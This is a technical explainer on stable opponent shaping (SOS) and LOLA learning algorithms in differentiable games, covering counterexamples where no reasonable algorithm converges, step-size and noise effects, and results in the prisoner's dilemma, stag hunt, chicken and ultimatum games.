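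The result covers every algorithm that computes the next parameters from earlier ones, with or without randomness. Letcher calls an algorithm reasonable if it meets two requirements:

- It stops only at fixed points of the game.
- With suitable settings, such as a small enough α, it has zero probability of converging from a random start to an unstable fixed point, where H is negative definite.

The second requirement is weak, because at an unstable fixed point every player could lower its loss by moving alone in any direction.

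The counterexample is a two-player game with the losses

L¹ = x⁶/6 − x²/2 + xy + g and L² = y⁶/6 − y²/2 − xy − g,

where g = ¼[y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²)].

Both losses grow without limit far from the origin. The terms −x²/2 and −y²/2 make the origin a local maximum of each player's loss in that player's own parameter, and the terms xy and −xy give the players opposite incentives near it. Letcher proves that the game has no other fixed point. At the origin, H has rows (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so uᵀHu = −‖u‖² and the point is unstable.

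A reasonable algorithm therefore cannot converge in this game. Either its parameters grow until both losses are infinite, or they keep moving within a bounded region forever. Letcher ran SOS, LOLA, LookAhead, competitive gradient descent and several other methods in this game with α = 0.01, and all 1,000 runs ended in cycling.

Letcher also proves that SOS cycles in a simpler, zero-sum game with

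L¹ = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4 and L² = −L¹.

The origin is again the only fixed point, and it is unstable. When steps are small, naive players move away from the origin where the dot product of (x, y) with ξ is negative, and towards it where it is positive. This product is x⁴ + y⁴ − x² − y². It is negative within distance 1 of the origin, except at the origin itself, and positive beyond distance √2. The players therefore end up circling in the ring between these distances. SOS changes the direction of each step only by terms of order α, so for small α its players circle there too.

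Neither of the rules that limit p prevents this. The alignment rule never restricts p in this game, and ‖ξ‖ stays above about 0.7 in the ring, so the players take full LOLA steps forever if b is 0.5 or less.

Letcher's proof treats the SOS step as smooth, although p jumps when ‖ξ‖ crosses b. The result still holds because the step is smooth and invertible on each side of the jump, so the argument that almost no starting point leads to the origin applies to each side separately.

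Algorithms can also fail to converge in games that have an SFP. Letcher modified the first game inside a small disc around the origin so that the origin became an SFP, with H positive definite, and the game still had no other fixed point. The local theorem for SOS applies at the origin, but the game is unchanged outside the disc, so players who start there may circle without ever entering it. Letcher proves that, for any reasonable algorithm and any fixed distribution of starting points over a bounded region, shrinking the disc can bring the probability of failure arbitrarily close to 1.

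The difficulty lies in these games, so a better rule for choosing p would not remove it. Letcher suggests that cycling may be the least bad outcome when the alternatives are infinite losses or stopping at a point that some player wants to leave. The 2020 paper left open whether such cycles arise in the large games that researchers care about. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026) studies a different learning algorithm, but it finds persistent oscillations in a class of games with dynamics over time when a game's only equilibrium is locally unstable.

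### A small enough α

Willi and colleagues prove that if α is above 1 in the cyclic game, LOLA and SOS diverge from every starting point except the origin, even from points close to the SFP. The factor given above exceeds 1 even with p = 0, and any amount of shaping increases it.

When α = 1, the factor is 1 + p². LookAhead players stay at the same distance from the origin, while SOS players drift outwards, very slowly at first because p is tiny near the origin. Once their distance reaches b, p jumps to 1 and the squared distance doubles at every step.

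The threshold of 1 depends on the scale of the losses. Matching pennies is another form of the cyclic game, but Willi and colleagues represent each player's strategy by the log-odds of showing heads, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of heads to the probability of tails. Near the equilibrium, this makes the interaction between the players a quarter as strong, so the threshold rises to α = 4. In their experiments with a look-ahead rate of 10, SOS and LOLA mostly failed to converge.

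Letcher and colleagues used α = 1 in the IPD, following the original LOLA experiments. No published result shows that this α is small enough for their theorem to apply. LookAhead's results in iterated matching pennies give some reason to doubt that it is. With α = 1, LookAhead missed the equilibrium in about 4 per cent of 300 runs, and Letcher suggests in the thesis that α may have been too large.

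The convergence theorem requires a small α, but reducing α weakens shaping relative to naive learning, because the naive part of an SOS step is proportional to α and the shaping part to α². Going from α = 1 to α = 0.03 makes shaping about 33 times weaker by this measure. Cooperation in the IPD has so far depended on a large α. When Willi and colleagues used a look-ahead rate of 0.03 in that game, every method they tested ended in mutual defection.

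Using separate rates eases this conflict, because players can keep the look-ahead rate α large and reduce the learning rate η to take shorter steps. In the cyclic game with α = 2, SOS diverges if η is also 2 but converges from any starting point if η is below 0.47.

However, too large a look-ahead rate can prevent convergence no matter how small η is. In the tandem game, this happens to LookAhead when the rate is above 1/2. Nobody seems to have calculated the corresponding limit for the IPD.

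### The tandem game has no invertible H

The tandem game is the main demonstration that SOS avoids arrogance, but its H is never invertible, so the convergence theorem does not apply to it. The theorem's conclusion is also false there, because players who start close to the SFP (1/2, 1/2) usually end at another point on the line of SFPs.

Letcher and colleagues argue that SOS cannot diverge in the tandem game because H is positive semi-definite everywhere. This reason is not sufficient, because H is also positive semi-definite everywhere in the cyclic game, where SOS can diverge.

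A direct calculation does prove convergence to the line for their settings, α = 0.1 and a = b = 0.5. Since x − y stays constant, only the sum s = x + y changes. LookAhead alone removes 32 per cent of the gap between s and 1 at each step.

- If s is above 1 or below 0, shaping opposes LookAhead. The alignment rule preserves at least half of LookAhead's step, so each SOS step removes between 16 and 32 per cent of the gap.
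- If s is between 0 and 1, shaping helps, and each step removes at least 32 per cent. The players do not overshoot, because the norm rule cuts p to at most 1/4 once the gap is below about 0.18.

The gap therefore shrinks by at least 16 per cent at every step. This result is stronger than the local theorem in that the players may start anywhere, but it holds only for this game and these settings.

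### Tit-for-tat lies at infinite parameters

The IPD raises a different problem. Gradient methods usually adjust the log-odds θ of each probability of cooperating, and the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) converts θ back into a probability. That probability can approach 0 or 1 but never reaches either at any finite θ.

Tit-for-tat cooperates with probability 1 in some situations and 0 in others, which requires infinite parameter values. Always defecting also requires infinite values. Players can approach these policies during training, but a theorem about finite fixed points cannot apply to either.

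The norm rule also behaves differently there. Each entry of ξ contains the slope of the sigmoid, q(1 − q) for a probability q. At log-odds of 7, q is about 0.999 and the slope is about 0.0009. As the probabilities approach 0 or 1, ξ therefore shrinks toward zero, and the norm rule turns shaping off even though no finite fixed point is near. Letcher observed that p fell to zero during training in the IPD and took this as a sign that the players were converging to fixed points, but the flat sigmoid would produce the same pattern.

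The theorem would still not cover tit-for-tat if the parameters were the probabilities themselves. Tit-for-tat would then lie at a corner of the allowed region, where the boundary can keep a player's strategy from changing even if the player's gradient is not zero.

### SOS against LOLA

The guarantees also assume that every player uses SOS. When an SOS player meets a LOLA player in the tandem game, they have no joint rest point. With α = 0.1, the LOLA player stops only when s = 4/3, while the SOS player, which sets its own p from its own gradients, stops only when s = 1.

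Suppose player 1 uses SOS with a = b = 0.5. The sum s settles at about 1.16. Player 1 then lowers x by 0.021 per step, and player 2 raises y by the same amount. Since L¹ = s² − 2x, player 1's loss rises by about 0.042 per step without limit, while player 2's loss falls just as fast. If they start at x = y = 1/2, their losses after 100 steps are about 4.4 and −4.0.

The table compares the methods that player 1 could use against LOLA. The figures come from applying the update rules directly.

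| Player 1's method | Sum s settles at | Rise in player 1's loss per step |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | 1.125 | 0.050 |
| LookAhead | 1.143 | 0.046 |
| SOS, b = 0.5 | 1.160 | 0.042 |
| SOS, b = 0.1 | 1.200 | 0.032 |
| LOLA | 1.333 | 0 |

With a smaller b, the SOS player can keep shaping at smaller gradients, so it yields to the LOLA player more slowly. But no choice of a and b between 0 and 1 stops the losses from growing. Any method that stops only where a player's own gradient is zero has this weakness against LOLA here, because player 1's gradient is zero only on the line s = 1 and the LOLA player does not stop there.

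Against a naive learner, SOS does settle, since both players can rest on the line.

### Sampled gradients

Reinforcement learners usually estimate their gradients from a limited number of games, so each estimate contains random error. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists reliance on high-variance higher-order derivatives among LOLA's main limitations, and SOS uses the same derivatives.

Random error can prevent convergence even for LookAhead. In *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively*, Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2020) studied the extragradient method, which takes a trial step along −ξ, measures the gradient there, and applies it from the original position. In the cyclic game this is identical to LookAhead, because each player's loss is linear in that player's own parameter.

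They added an error with mean zero and variance σ² to one player's gradient. After one step, the average squared distance from the origin is

(1 − α² + α⁴) × (previous average) + (1 + α²)α²σ².

The pull towards the origin and the new error are both of order α², so reducing α weakens them by the same factor. For a constant α below 1, the average settles at σ²(1 + α²)/(1 − α²), which is 1.02σ² at α = 0.1 and still slightly above σ² at α = 0.01. Hsieh and colleagues prove that the average stays away from zero under any schedule of step sizes, even one that shrinks to zero. In experiments reported in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Extragradient for Bilinear Games* (2021), cutting the step size from 0.01 to 0.0025 likewise brought the players no closer to equilibrium.

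Using separate rates again helps. With a look-ahead rate of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.01, the average settles at about 0.013σ². Hsieh and colleagues prove that the average falls to zero if both rates shrink over time on suitable schedules and the learning rate shrinks faster.

Other positive results need conditions that the cyclic game does not meet:

- *Computing Equilibria in Stochastic Nonconvex and Non-monotone Games via Gradient-Response Schemes* (2025) proves that sampled gradient learning converges with probability 1 if a step along −ξ always has a component towards the solutions. In the cyclic game, −ξ is at right angles to the direction of the origin.
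- *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) uses a similar condition, with a unique equilibrium, to show that sampled play comes close to equilibrium with high probability.
- *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* (2026) proves that naive learning with persistent noise converges to the set of Nash equilibria in co-coercive games. In these games, any difference between ξ at two points must come with enough pull between them. The tandem game qualifies and the cyclic game does not.

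*Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) provides a more general convergence result. Players have a positive probability of converging to a locally stable point if they can keep returning to its neighbourhood, the update is continuous, the parameters stay bounded, the noise averages to zero and the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule. LookAhead can meet these conditions if its look-ahead rate stays fixed while its learning rate shrinks.

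SOS does not fit them, because p jumps and depends on the sampled gradients themselves. At an SFP the true ξ is zero, but the measured ξ is noisy. If the noise has total variance σ² and its length rarely exceeds b, the norm rule's cap on p averages about σ² instead of zero. If the noise is usually longer than b, the norm rule mostly permits full shaping. The alignment rule may still reduce p, but it also uses noisy gradients. There seems to be no published convergence theorem for SOS with sampled gradients.

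The available evidence is experimental. Letcher and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network on samples from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions. In this setup, one neural network produces artificial data and another is trained to distinguish them from real data. LOLA learned the mixture but often moved away from it after 8,000 to 10,000 steps, while SOS stayed stable.

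## Does stable opponent shaping cooperate as well as LOLA?

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), stable opponent shaping (SOS) cooperates about as much as LOLA. Letcher tested this in the 2018 thesis with memory-one policies and exact gradients. Each method had 300 runs of 500 learning steps, and the policies started with a near-even chance of cooperating. Both methods used α = 1, and SOS also used a = 0.5 and b = 0.1.

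The thesis applied the same settings to a repeated stag hunt. Two hunters get 2 each if both hunt the stag. A hunter who hunts a hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and a hunter who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. The loss is the negative of the average payoff per round, so lower is better in both games.

| Method | IPD: mean loss | IPD: tit-for-tat share | Stag hunt: mean loss | Stag hunt: stag share |
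|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOS | 1.06 | 78.9% | −1.90 | 62.9% |
| LOLA | 1.09 | 80.3% | −1.89 | 61.7% |
| SGA | 1.77 | 34.9% | −1.61 | 57.5% |
| LookAhead | 1.93 | 24.2% | −1.58 | 52.3% |
| Naive learning | 2.00 | 20.3% | −1.63 | 53.2% |

Symplectic gradient adjustment (SGA), a method from Balduzzi and colleagues, uses the antisymmetric part of H to stop players from circling. Like LookAhead, it does not shape the opponent.

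### Reading the prisoner's dilemma results

To calculate the tit-for-tat share, Letcher took the pair of cooperation probabilities that the two players had learned for each of the five situations in a memory-one policy and checked whether it lay in the corner that tit-for-tat prescribes.

Two players who always defect score 20 per cent on this measure, because tit-for-tat also has both players defect after mutual defection. They don't match it after a round in which only one player defected, because tit-for-tat would then have one of them cooperate. LookAhead's 24.2 per cent is barely above their score. On a scale where constant defection scores 0 and perfect tit-for-tat scores 100, SOS scores about 74, LOLA 75 and LookAhead 5.

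SOS has the lower loss although LOLA has the higher tit-for-tat share, which is possible because players can cooperate almost all the time without playing exact tit-for-tat. Neither difference is large enough to rank the two methods. The losses have standard deviations of about 0.2 across runs, so the gap of 0.03 is less than two standard errors.

SOS needs suitable settings to match LOLA. Letcher found that its results in games like the IPD depended on a small b, while the choice of a mattered less. The thesis does not report how cooperation falls as b rises.

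Later experiments agree with the original result. In 2022, Willi and colleagues found that SOS and LOLA both learned tit-for-tat with a look-ahead rate of 1, although every method defected when the rate was much lower. In *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024), Qiao, Hu and colleagues ran each method 100 times and reported a loss per player of 1.00 for both SOS and LOLA, compared with 2.00 for competitive gradient descent (CGD), which does not shape opponents.

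### A prisoner's dilemma with transparent players

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Adrian Hutter, 2020, revised in 2021) studies cooperation without repeated rounds. Each player can predict how the other will act towards it and base its own choice on that prediction. To stop the players from predicting each other forever, each must act without a prediction at least one time in a thousand. The players get 30 each for mutual cooperation and 10 each for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 40, and the player it exploits gets nothing.

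With a learning rate of 1 and a look-ahead rate near 3, mutual cooperation was almost certain after 1,000 learning steps. The results were much the same whether both players used LOLA, both used SOS, or one used each.

At a look-ahead rate of 1, two LOLA players averaged 28.80 and two SOS players averaged 26.98. The gap of 1.82 is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 1.65, so SOS may cooperate a little less reliably at this rate. Payoffs under both methods kept fluctuating after 200 steps, and Hutter inferred that the players were still trying to take advantage of each other.

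Another of these experiments suggests what may happen after SOS turns its shaping off. Hutter started the players close to a cooperative policy. Two naive learners began to lose cooperation after a few hundred steps, while two LOLA players kept cooperating for the full 1,000. Naive learners drifted towards unconditional cooperation, which left the opponent free to defect, and LOLA's shaping term opposed this drift.

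Hutter did not repeat this test with SOS, but in ordinary runs from random starts, SOS players with look-ahead rates of 1 and 3 kept cooperating for 1,000 steps. Letcher's IPD runs stopped after 500 steps, so they cannot rule out a slow decline in cooperation after p reaches zero.

### The stag hunt and matching pennies

In Letcher's stag hunt, shaping raised the average payoff from about 1.6 to 1.9. SOS and LOLA differed by 0.01, well within the error. LookAhead did no better than naive learning.

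The shares in the table's last column are closer together than the payoffs because they count all five situations, including those players rarely reach. As in the IPD, a pair can earn nearly the full payoff without choosing the cooperative action in every situation.

Iterated matching pennies is a zero-sum game, so neither player can gain from cooperation and the game tests only convergence. SOS and LOLA both reached the equilibrium in all 300 runs. The average loss was zero for every method because one player's gains are the other's losses, so it can't be used to compare the methods.

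### The dual game

So far, these results give no reason to prefer SOS to LOLA, so Letcher built the dual game, in which a player needs both shaping and restraint to succeed. Each player controls two parameters, one in the logistic game and one in the humility game, which is the earlier version of the tandem game. A player's loss is its logistic loss plus one fifth of its humility loss.

The logistic half has a good stable fixed point (SFP) and a bad one, and shaping steers players towards the good one. The humility half has a line of SFPs that LOLA overshoots.

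| Method | Mean loss | Runs reaching the good logistic SFP | Runs reaching the humility line |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOS | −3.85 | 99.8% | 100% |
| LOLA | 0.59 | 99.9% | 0% |
| LookAhead | −1.90 | 50.3% | 100% |
| Naive learning | −1.89 | 49.3% | 100% |

The mean losses follow almost exactly from the two halves of the game. LookAhead reaches the good logistic SFP in half its runs and the bad one in the rest, so its mean loss of −1.90 is close to the average of their losses, −3.86 and 0.09. With α = 1, the humility half behaves like the tandem game with α = 0.1, except that all parameters and losses are ten times as large. LOLA's extra loss there is therefore ten times 4/9, or about 4.44, and adding this to −3.86 gives 0.58, close to the reported 0.59.

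By this calculation, LOLA's humility parameters sum to about 13.3. The thesis describes them as near the line where the sum is 11, but a sum near 11 would give a much smaller loss than the one in its table.

The timing in the dual game helps SOS. From the origin, both rules allow p = 1 for about the first five steps, because shaping and LookAhead push the humility parameters in the same direction. During these steps, the full shaping term can move the logistic parameters towards the good SFP. By the time the humility half requires a smaller p, which SFP the logistic parameters will approach is largely settled.

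SOS uses one p for both halves of the dual game. A harder test would be a game in which the players must first avoid overshooting and then choose between SFPs. Letcher calls the dual game artificial. It shows that SOS can combine the advantages of both methods, but not how often it does so in games not designed for the purpose.

### The tandem game and a generative network

In 2018, Letcher and colleagues measured an average loss in the tandem game of zero for SOS and 4/9 for LOLA across 300 runs. In 2024, Qiao and colleagues found average losses within about 0.02 of zero for SOS. Their LOLA players lost about 1.31 each, which is the extra loss that LOLA's formula gives at α = 0.15.

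SOS loses its advantage over LOLA at large look-ahead rates. Willi and colleagues found in 2022 that both algorithms diverged in the tandem game at a rate of 1.

In 100 runs with all rates at 0.1, Hutter also found that LOLA players gained at the expense of SOS players in this game. Hutter describes the choice between the two methods as a prisoner's dilemma, like the choice between LOLA and naive learning.

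The 2018 paper also compared SOS and LOLA with other methods by training a generative adversarial network to learn a mixture of distributions. Networks trained on this task often reproduce only some parts of the mixture. The generator and discriminator each had six layers of 384 neurons.

SOS, LOLA and consensus optimisation (a method designed for two-player zero-sum games) all covered the whole mixture. SOS and consensus optimisation came slightly closer to the true distribution than the others, LookAhead learned much more slowly, and naive learning jumped between parts of the mixture. Letcher and colleagues chose each method's learning rate based on its results after 8,000 steps. The experiment supports SOS as a stable training method for larger networks, but it does not measure cooperation.

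### When both players miss a better outcome

Shaping does not guarantee a good result even when both players prefer the same outcome. Qiao and colleagues used a single-round stag hunt in which each player gets 4 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. A player who hunts stag alone gets −10, while the other gets 3. SOS, LOLA and CGD all ended with an average payoff of 0.90, close to the payoff when both hunt hare.

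Hunting the stag is much riskier in Qiao and colleagues' version than in Letcher's repeated stag hunt, which may explain why the results appear to conflict. If the opponent hunts the stag with probability q, hunting the stag in Qiao and colleagues' version pays 4q − 10(1 − q), and hunting the hare pays 3q + (1 − q). The stag is the better choice only if q is above 11/12. In a single round of Letcher's version, the threshold is only 1/2. Players who start near even odds are therefore far below the threshold in Qiao and colleagues' version but close to it in Letcher's. Repetition also lets players respond to what the other did in the previous round, which is impossible in a single-round game.

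The same study tested SOS and LOLA in a game where one player chooses up or down and the other chooses left or right. The only Nash equilibrium gives the players 2 and 1, but another outcome would give them both more, 3 and 2. Both algorithms ended at the equilibrium.

Qiao and colleagues also generated up to 5,000 random single-round games with payoffs between −7 and 7. In the largest sample, the average loss was −2.58 for SOS, −2.59 for LOLA and −2.57 for CGD, against a benchmark of −3.50 for the best outcomes. SOS matched LOLA, but CGD did equally well without shaping, so these results are only weak evidence of how much of LOLA's shaping SOS keeps.

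### Chicken

The game of chicken has two equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and each driver prefers the one where they go straight. Willi and colleagues used payoffs of 0 each if both swerve, −100 each if they crash, and, if only one swerves, −1 for that driver and 1 for the other. At a look-ahead rate of 0.5, SOS and first-order LOLA crashed, while exact LOLA and CGD swerved.

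We can explain the crash by calculating one round in which both players start with an even chance of driving straight and α = 0.5.

1. Because a crash is so costly, player 1 expects player 2 to take a large step towards swerving. That step would lower player 2's log-odds of driving straight by 6.1, and so its probability from 50 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.
2. The first-order expansion replaces the curve between log-odds and probability with a straight line. On this line, the probability falls by 1.53, from 0.5 to about −1.
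3. With this impossible forecast, the danger of a crash enters player 1's gradient with the wrong sign, as if it were a reward for driving straight. LookAhead's part of the step raises player 1's log-odds of driving straight by 13.
4. The shaping term points the same way and adds another 20. Neither of the rules for p restricts it, because shaping agrees with LookAhead and the naive gradient is large.

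Player 2 does the same. After one step, each player's chance of swerving is less than one in a hundred trillion, and the sigmoid is so flat there that further learning cannot reverse the step. Exact LOLA uses the correct forecast of 0.2 per cent and raises the log-odds by only about 0.27.

The alignment rule cannot prevent this failure because LookAhead's own direction is wrong. From even odds, LookAhead's direction is wrong whenever α exceeds 0.16. The failure does not contradict the SOS theorems, which require a small enough α, but it shows how much damage a large α can do.

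Removing the first-order expansion may not be enough to prevent crashes. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) used the same payoffs and found that two LOLA players averaged −85.96, close to the payoff for a certain crash. Their formula for LOLA does not contain the expansion, which suggests that exact LOLA does not always swerve either. They did not test SOS.

Hutter compared exact versions of LOLA and SOS in the game of chicken between transparent players. Two naive learners always ended with one swerving and the other driving straight. At some intermediate look-ahead rates, two LOLA players were most likely to both swerve. The results for two SOS players did not differ significantly from those for naive learners at any rate tested.

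This is the clearest case of SOS cooperating less than LOLA, but the size of the difference is uncertain. At a look-ahead rate of 1, two LOLA players averaged 22.5 and two SOS players averaged 21.4, each with a margin of error of nearly 4. Mutual swerving would have given each player 30, and the average of the two unequal outcomes was 20.

SOS still shaped its opponents in this game, but in one match this produced a winner and not a compromise. A player with a look-ahead rate of 3 moved towards driving straight unconditionally, while its opponent, with a rate of 1, learned to swerve and ended with an average payoff of zero.

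### The ultimatum game

The players also prefer different outcomes in the ultimatum game. A proposer divides $10, either equally or by keeping $8 and offering $2. The responder always accepts an equal split but can reject the unequal one, in which case both get nothing. If the responder is likely to reject $2, the proposer has a reason to offer $5.

Hutter showed why an SOS responder cannot learn to make this threat. Whatever the proposer's current strategy, accepting $2 is better than getting nothing, so the responder's naive gradient always favours acceptance. Its LookAhead gradient does too, because $2 is worth accepting however often the proposer makes unequal offers. The alignment rule keeps the SOS step within 90 degrees of LookAhead's step, and since the responder has only one parameter, both steps must have the same sign.

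A LOLA responder is not restricted in this way. With a look-ahead rate of 1, its gradient points towards rejection in part of the parameter space, because rejection would push the proposer towards an equal split.

Hutter's argument holds at every look-ahead rate for exact SOS, but only up to a rate of 1.35 for first-order SOS. Above that rate, the expansion can predict a probability greater than 1 that the proposer will offer an equal split, and LookAhead's gradient can then change sign.

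LOLA's freedom to threaten has brought little benefit in practice. Willi and colleagues found that neither SOS nor LOLA consistently reached the equal split at a look-ahead rate of 5. In one set of 100 runs by Qiao and colleagues, proposers averaged $6.89 and responders $3.01 with SOS, compared with $7.20 and $2.80 with LOLA. In another set, LOLA's split was slightly more equal than SOS's.

Equal splits in a third of cases would produce roughly these averages. Some equal splits can arise without a deliberate threat. If the responder starts with less than a 5/8 chance of accepting $2, the proposer's own gradient already points towards an equal offer.

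### How much depends on the type of game?

In November 2026, Lee and colleagues published a tournament that gives a wider comparison for LOLA, but not for stable opponent shaping. Their version of LOLA estimated the opponent's policy from its actions and updated after each of 50 matches. They scaled the scores for matches between copies of the same method so that the best tournament entrant got 1 and the worst got 0.

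| Game | LOLA | Naive learning |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 0.428 | 0.031 |
| Stag hunt | 0.554 | 0.101 |
| Chicken | 0.516 | 0.848 |

LOLA did better than naive learning in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is an obvious shared goal. It did worse in chicken, where each player prefers a different equilibrium. If SOS reproduces LOLA's shaping, it should have the same weakness, but the tournament did not include SOS.

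Hutter's experiments provide the closest controlled comparison for SOS. The prisoner's dilemma and chicken had the same payoffs, except that mutual defection paid each player 10 in the prisoner's dilemma and −30 in chicken. SOS players almost always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but in chicken they reached the same unequal outcomes as naive learners.

The type of game is only part of the explanation, however. In Qiao and colleagues' stag hunt, both players wanted the same outcome but failed to reach it. In Hutter's repeated version of chicken, where each choice depended on the last round, mutual swerving was more common than in the single-round version over a wide range of look-ahead rates.

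## What do players lose when they must stay at stable fixed points?

In the tandem game, LOLA players lose by leaving a stable fixed point (SFP), and stable opponent shaping (SOS) prevents this loss. But in any game, SOS can converge only to fixed points, even when both players would gain by leaving them.

### A fixed point worth leaving

Letcher gives an example in the thesis, a variant of the cyclic game with losses

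L¹ = xy − y and L² = −xy + x.

The simultaneous gradient is ξ = (y, −x), as in the cyclic game, so the origin is the only fixed point. It is an SFP where both losses are zero, and SOS can converge only there.

The shaping term is χ = (1 − x, 1 − y), so the LOLA gradient is (y + 2αx − α, −x + 2αy − α). Setting both entries to zero gives LOLA's rest point:

x = α(2α − 1)/(1 + 4α²) and y = α(1 + 2α)/(1 + 4α²).

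The thesis misprints y as 2α/(1 + 4α²), but the correct value still supports its conclusion that both players do better than at the stable fixed point if α is below 1/2.

| α | Player 1's loss | Player 2's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | −0.124 | −0.068 |
| 0.25 | −0.330 | −0.070 |
| 0.5 | −0.500 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.514 | 0.041 |

The gain is not immediate. With α = 0.1, the first LOLA step from the origin takes the players to (0.01, 0.01), where player 1 has gained 0.0099 and player 2 has lost the same amount. They then spiral towards the rest point, and both losses stay below zero from the 18th step onwards.

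The players lose this gain under SOS. Suppose they switch to SOS at LOLA's rest point, with α = 0.1, a = 0.5 and b = 0.1. The alignment rule halves the shaping, and the players start to move. After 15 steps they are within distance b of the origin, where the norm rule cuts p to less than 0.01. Every later step brings them closer to the origin, and both losses return to zero.

LOLA itself reduces the losses only slightly compared with what is possible. On the line y = 1/2, the losses are (x − 1)/2 and x/2, so both fall without limit as x decreases, but neither method leads the players to these ever-lower losses.

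### What the naive gradients leave out

LOLA can find this gain because the terms −y and +x, which depend only on the opponent's parameter, affect χ but not ξ or H.

A similar split exists in games with finitely many actions. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) divides the payoffs of any such game into three components. The potential component captures shared interests, the harmonic component captures conflicts, and the "nonstrategic" component of each player's payoff depends only on what the other players do. The nonstrategic component doesn't affect which outcomes are Nash equilibria, but it helps determine how good they are. The paper also shows that changing this component alone can make the Nash equilibria coincide with the Pareto optimal outcomes, where no player can do better without another doing worse.

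For example, the single-round prisoner's dilemma can be modified so that each player loses two points whenever its opponent cooperates. Defecting still scores one point more than cooperating, so ξ and H stay the same and naive learners still defect. But mutual cooperation now gives each player −3, while mutual defection gives each −2, the most that either player can get. A method that uses only ξ and H takes exactly the same steps in both games, even though mutual defection is the best outcome in the modified game and worse for both players than mutual cooperation in the original.

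### Good points that are unstable, and bad points that are stable

The definition of an SFP also uses only ξ and H, so it has the same limitation. In the thesis game with losses x²/2 + 2xy and y²/2 + 2xy, the origin is a strict saddle, and both players gain by moving away along the line y = −x. Letcher adds 2y² to the first loss and 2x² to the second, which turns them into

L¹ = (x + 2y)²/2 and L² = (y + 2x)²/2.

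Both losses now have their minimum at the origin, so neither player can do better elsewhere. But ξ and H have not changed, so the origin is still a strict saddle. Naive learners again leave it along y = −x, where each loss is now x²/2 and grows without limit.

Shaping does not solve this problem. With α = 0.1, each step multiplies the players' displacement along that line by 1.10 under naive learning, 1.12 under LookAhead, 1.08 under LOLA, and a factor between 1.08 and 1.12 under SOS. Letcher calls the example pathological because the player harmed by the added terms cannot control them.

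The opposite problem occurs in a game with losses 2x² + 3xy and 2y² + 3xy. The eigenvalues of H are 7 and 1, so the origin is an SFP, and neither player can reduce its loss by moving alone. But if they move together to (ε, −ε), both losses fall from 0 to −ε², and they keep falling as ε grows.

With α = 0.1, LOLA and SOS both converge to the origin of this game. With α = 0.2, a LOLA step multiplies displacement along y = −x by 1.04, so the players escape and both losses fall without limit. At the same α, SOS with a = 0.5 brings the players back to the origin from any starting point, because the alignment rule that prevents arrogance in the tandem game preserves enough of LookAhead's step. The players therefore lose the mutual gain they would get under LOLA.

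### Strong Nash equilibria

Letcher suggests strong Nash equilibria as a better goal. A Nash equilibrium is strong if no small joint move makes every player better off. This definition gives the right answer in all the examples above. The origin qualifies when both losses are lowest there, but not when the players can gain by leaving together. However, Letcher points out that ξ and H are not enough to identify strong Nash equilibria, so no method based only on ξ and H can guarantee convergence to them.

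SOS and LOLA also compute the gradient of each player's loss with respect to the opponent's parameters, which provides a partial test of whether a fixed point is a strong Nash equilibrium. If ∇₂L¹ and ∇₁L² are both nonzero at the fixed point, it is not one. Neither loss depends to first order on its own player's parameters there, so both losses fall if player 1 takes a small step against ∇₁L² and player 2 takes one against ∇₂L¹.

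A second difficulty is that some games have no strong Nash equilibrium, so an algorithm that stopped only at strong Nash equilibria would never stop in them. The tandem game has none, because both gradients equal 2 at every SFP and both riders would therefore gain by easing off together. The variant of the cyclic game has none either, since its only fixed point fails the test.

In soft second-order LOLA, each player predicts a LOLA step and takes it as given. The players then move in the direction indicated by the test. This explains Letcher's result that, under the conditions given earlier, the method's first small step away from a Nash equilibrium lowers both losses. In the variant of the cyclic game with α = 0.1, the step takes the players from the origin to (−0.001, 0.001), and each loss falls by about 0.001.

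The improvement does not last for both players. They eventually settle near (−0.011, −0.009), where player 1's loss is 0.009 and player 2's is −0.011. Player 1 would have done better to stay at the stable fixed point.

### Settling too early

SOS can also stop shaping before the players reach a good outcome. The norm rule reduces p wherever ξ is small, whether the players are near a good SFP, near a bad one, or in a region where the losses are merely flat. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), ξ is small near mutual defection as well as near tit-for-tat, which is why Letcher and colleagues set b as low as 0.1 for that game.

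A calculation shows how small b has to be. Suppose both players cooperate with probability q regardless of the previous round. Cooperating instead of defecting then loses a player one point and has no effect on later rounds. If the losses are discounted sums over all rounds, as in Letcher's thesis, the length of ξ is about 4.3 when q is 50 per cent. It falls below 0.1 only when q is about 0.3 per cent, so shaping can continue for a long time.

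If the losses are averages per round, ξ is 25 times shorter. Its length at even odds is then only 0.17, so with b = 0.2 the norm rule would reduce p to 0.03 before the players had learned anything. With b = 0.1, the rule cuts the shaping once q is below about 10 per cent.

A small b helps players avoid mutual defection, but it does little for players who have already settled into it. As q approaches zero, the shaping term shrinks in proportion to q³, while ξ shrinks in proportion to q, so even full LOLA steps contain almost no shaping. A small b can also shrink the region from which SOS converges.

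The alignment rule can lead to a bad SFP whatever the value of b. Suppose two players start the logistic game, which has a good SFP and a bad one, at x = y = −0.1 with α = 1. One LOLA step takes both parameters to about 0.3, and they then continue to the good SFP. LookAhead points towards the bad SFP, and on the line x = y the alignment rule prevents shaping from reversing that direction. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the first SOS step takes both parameters to −0.17, and they then continue to the bad SFP.

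SOS almost always avoids this outcome in the dual game, where the humility half keeps p high during the early steps.

### Are LOLA's rest points equilibria of another kind?

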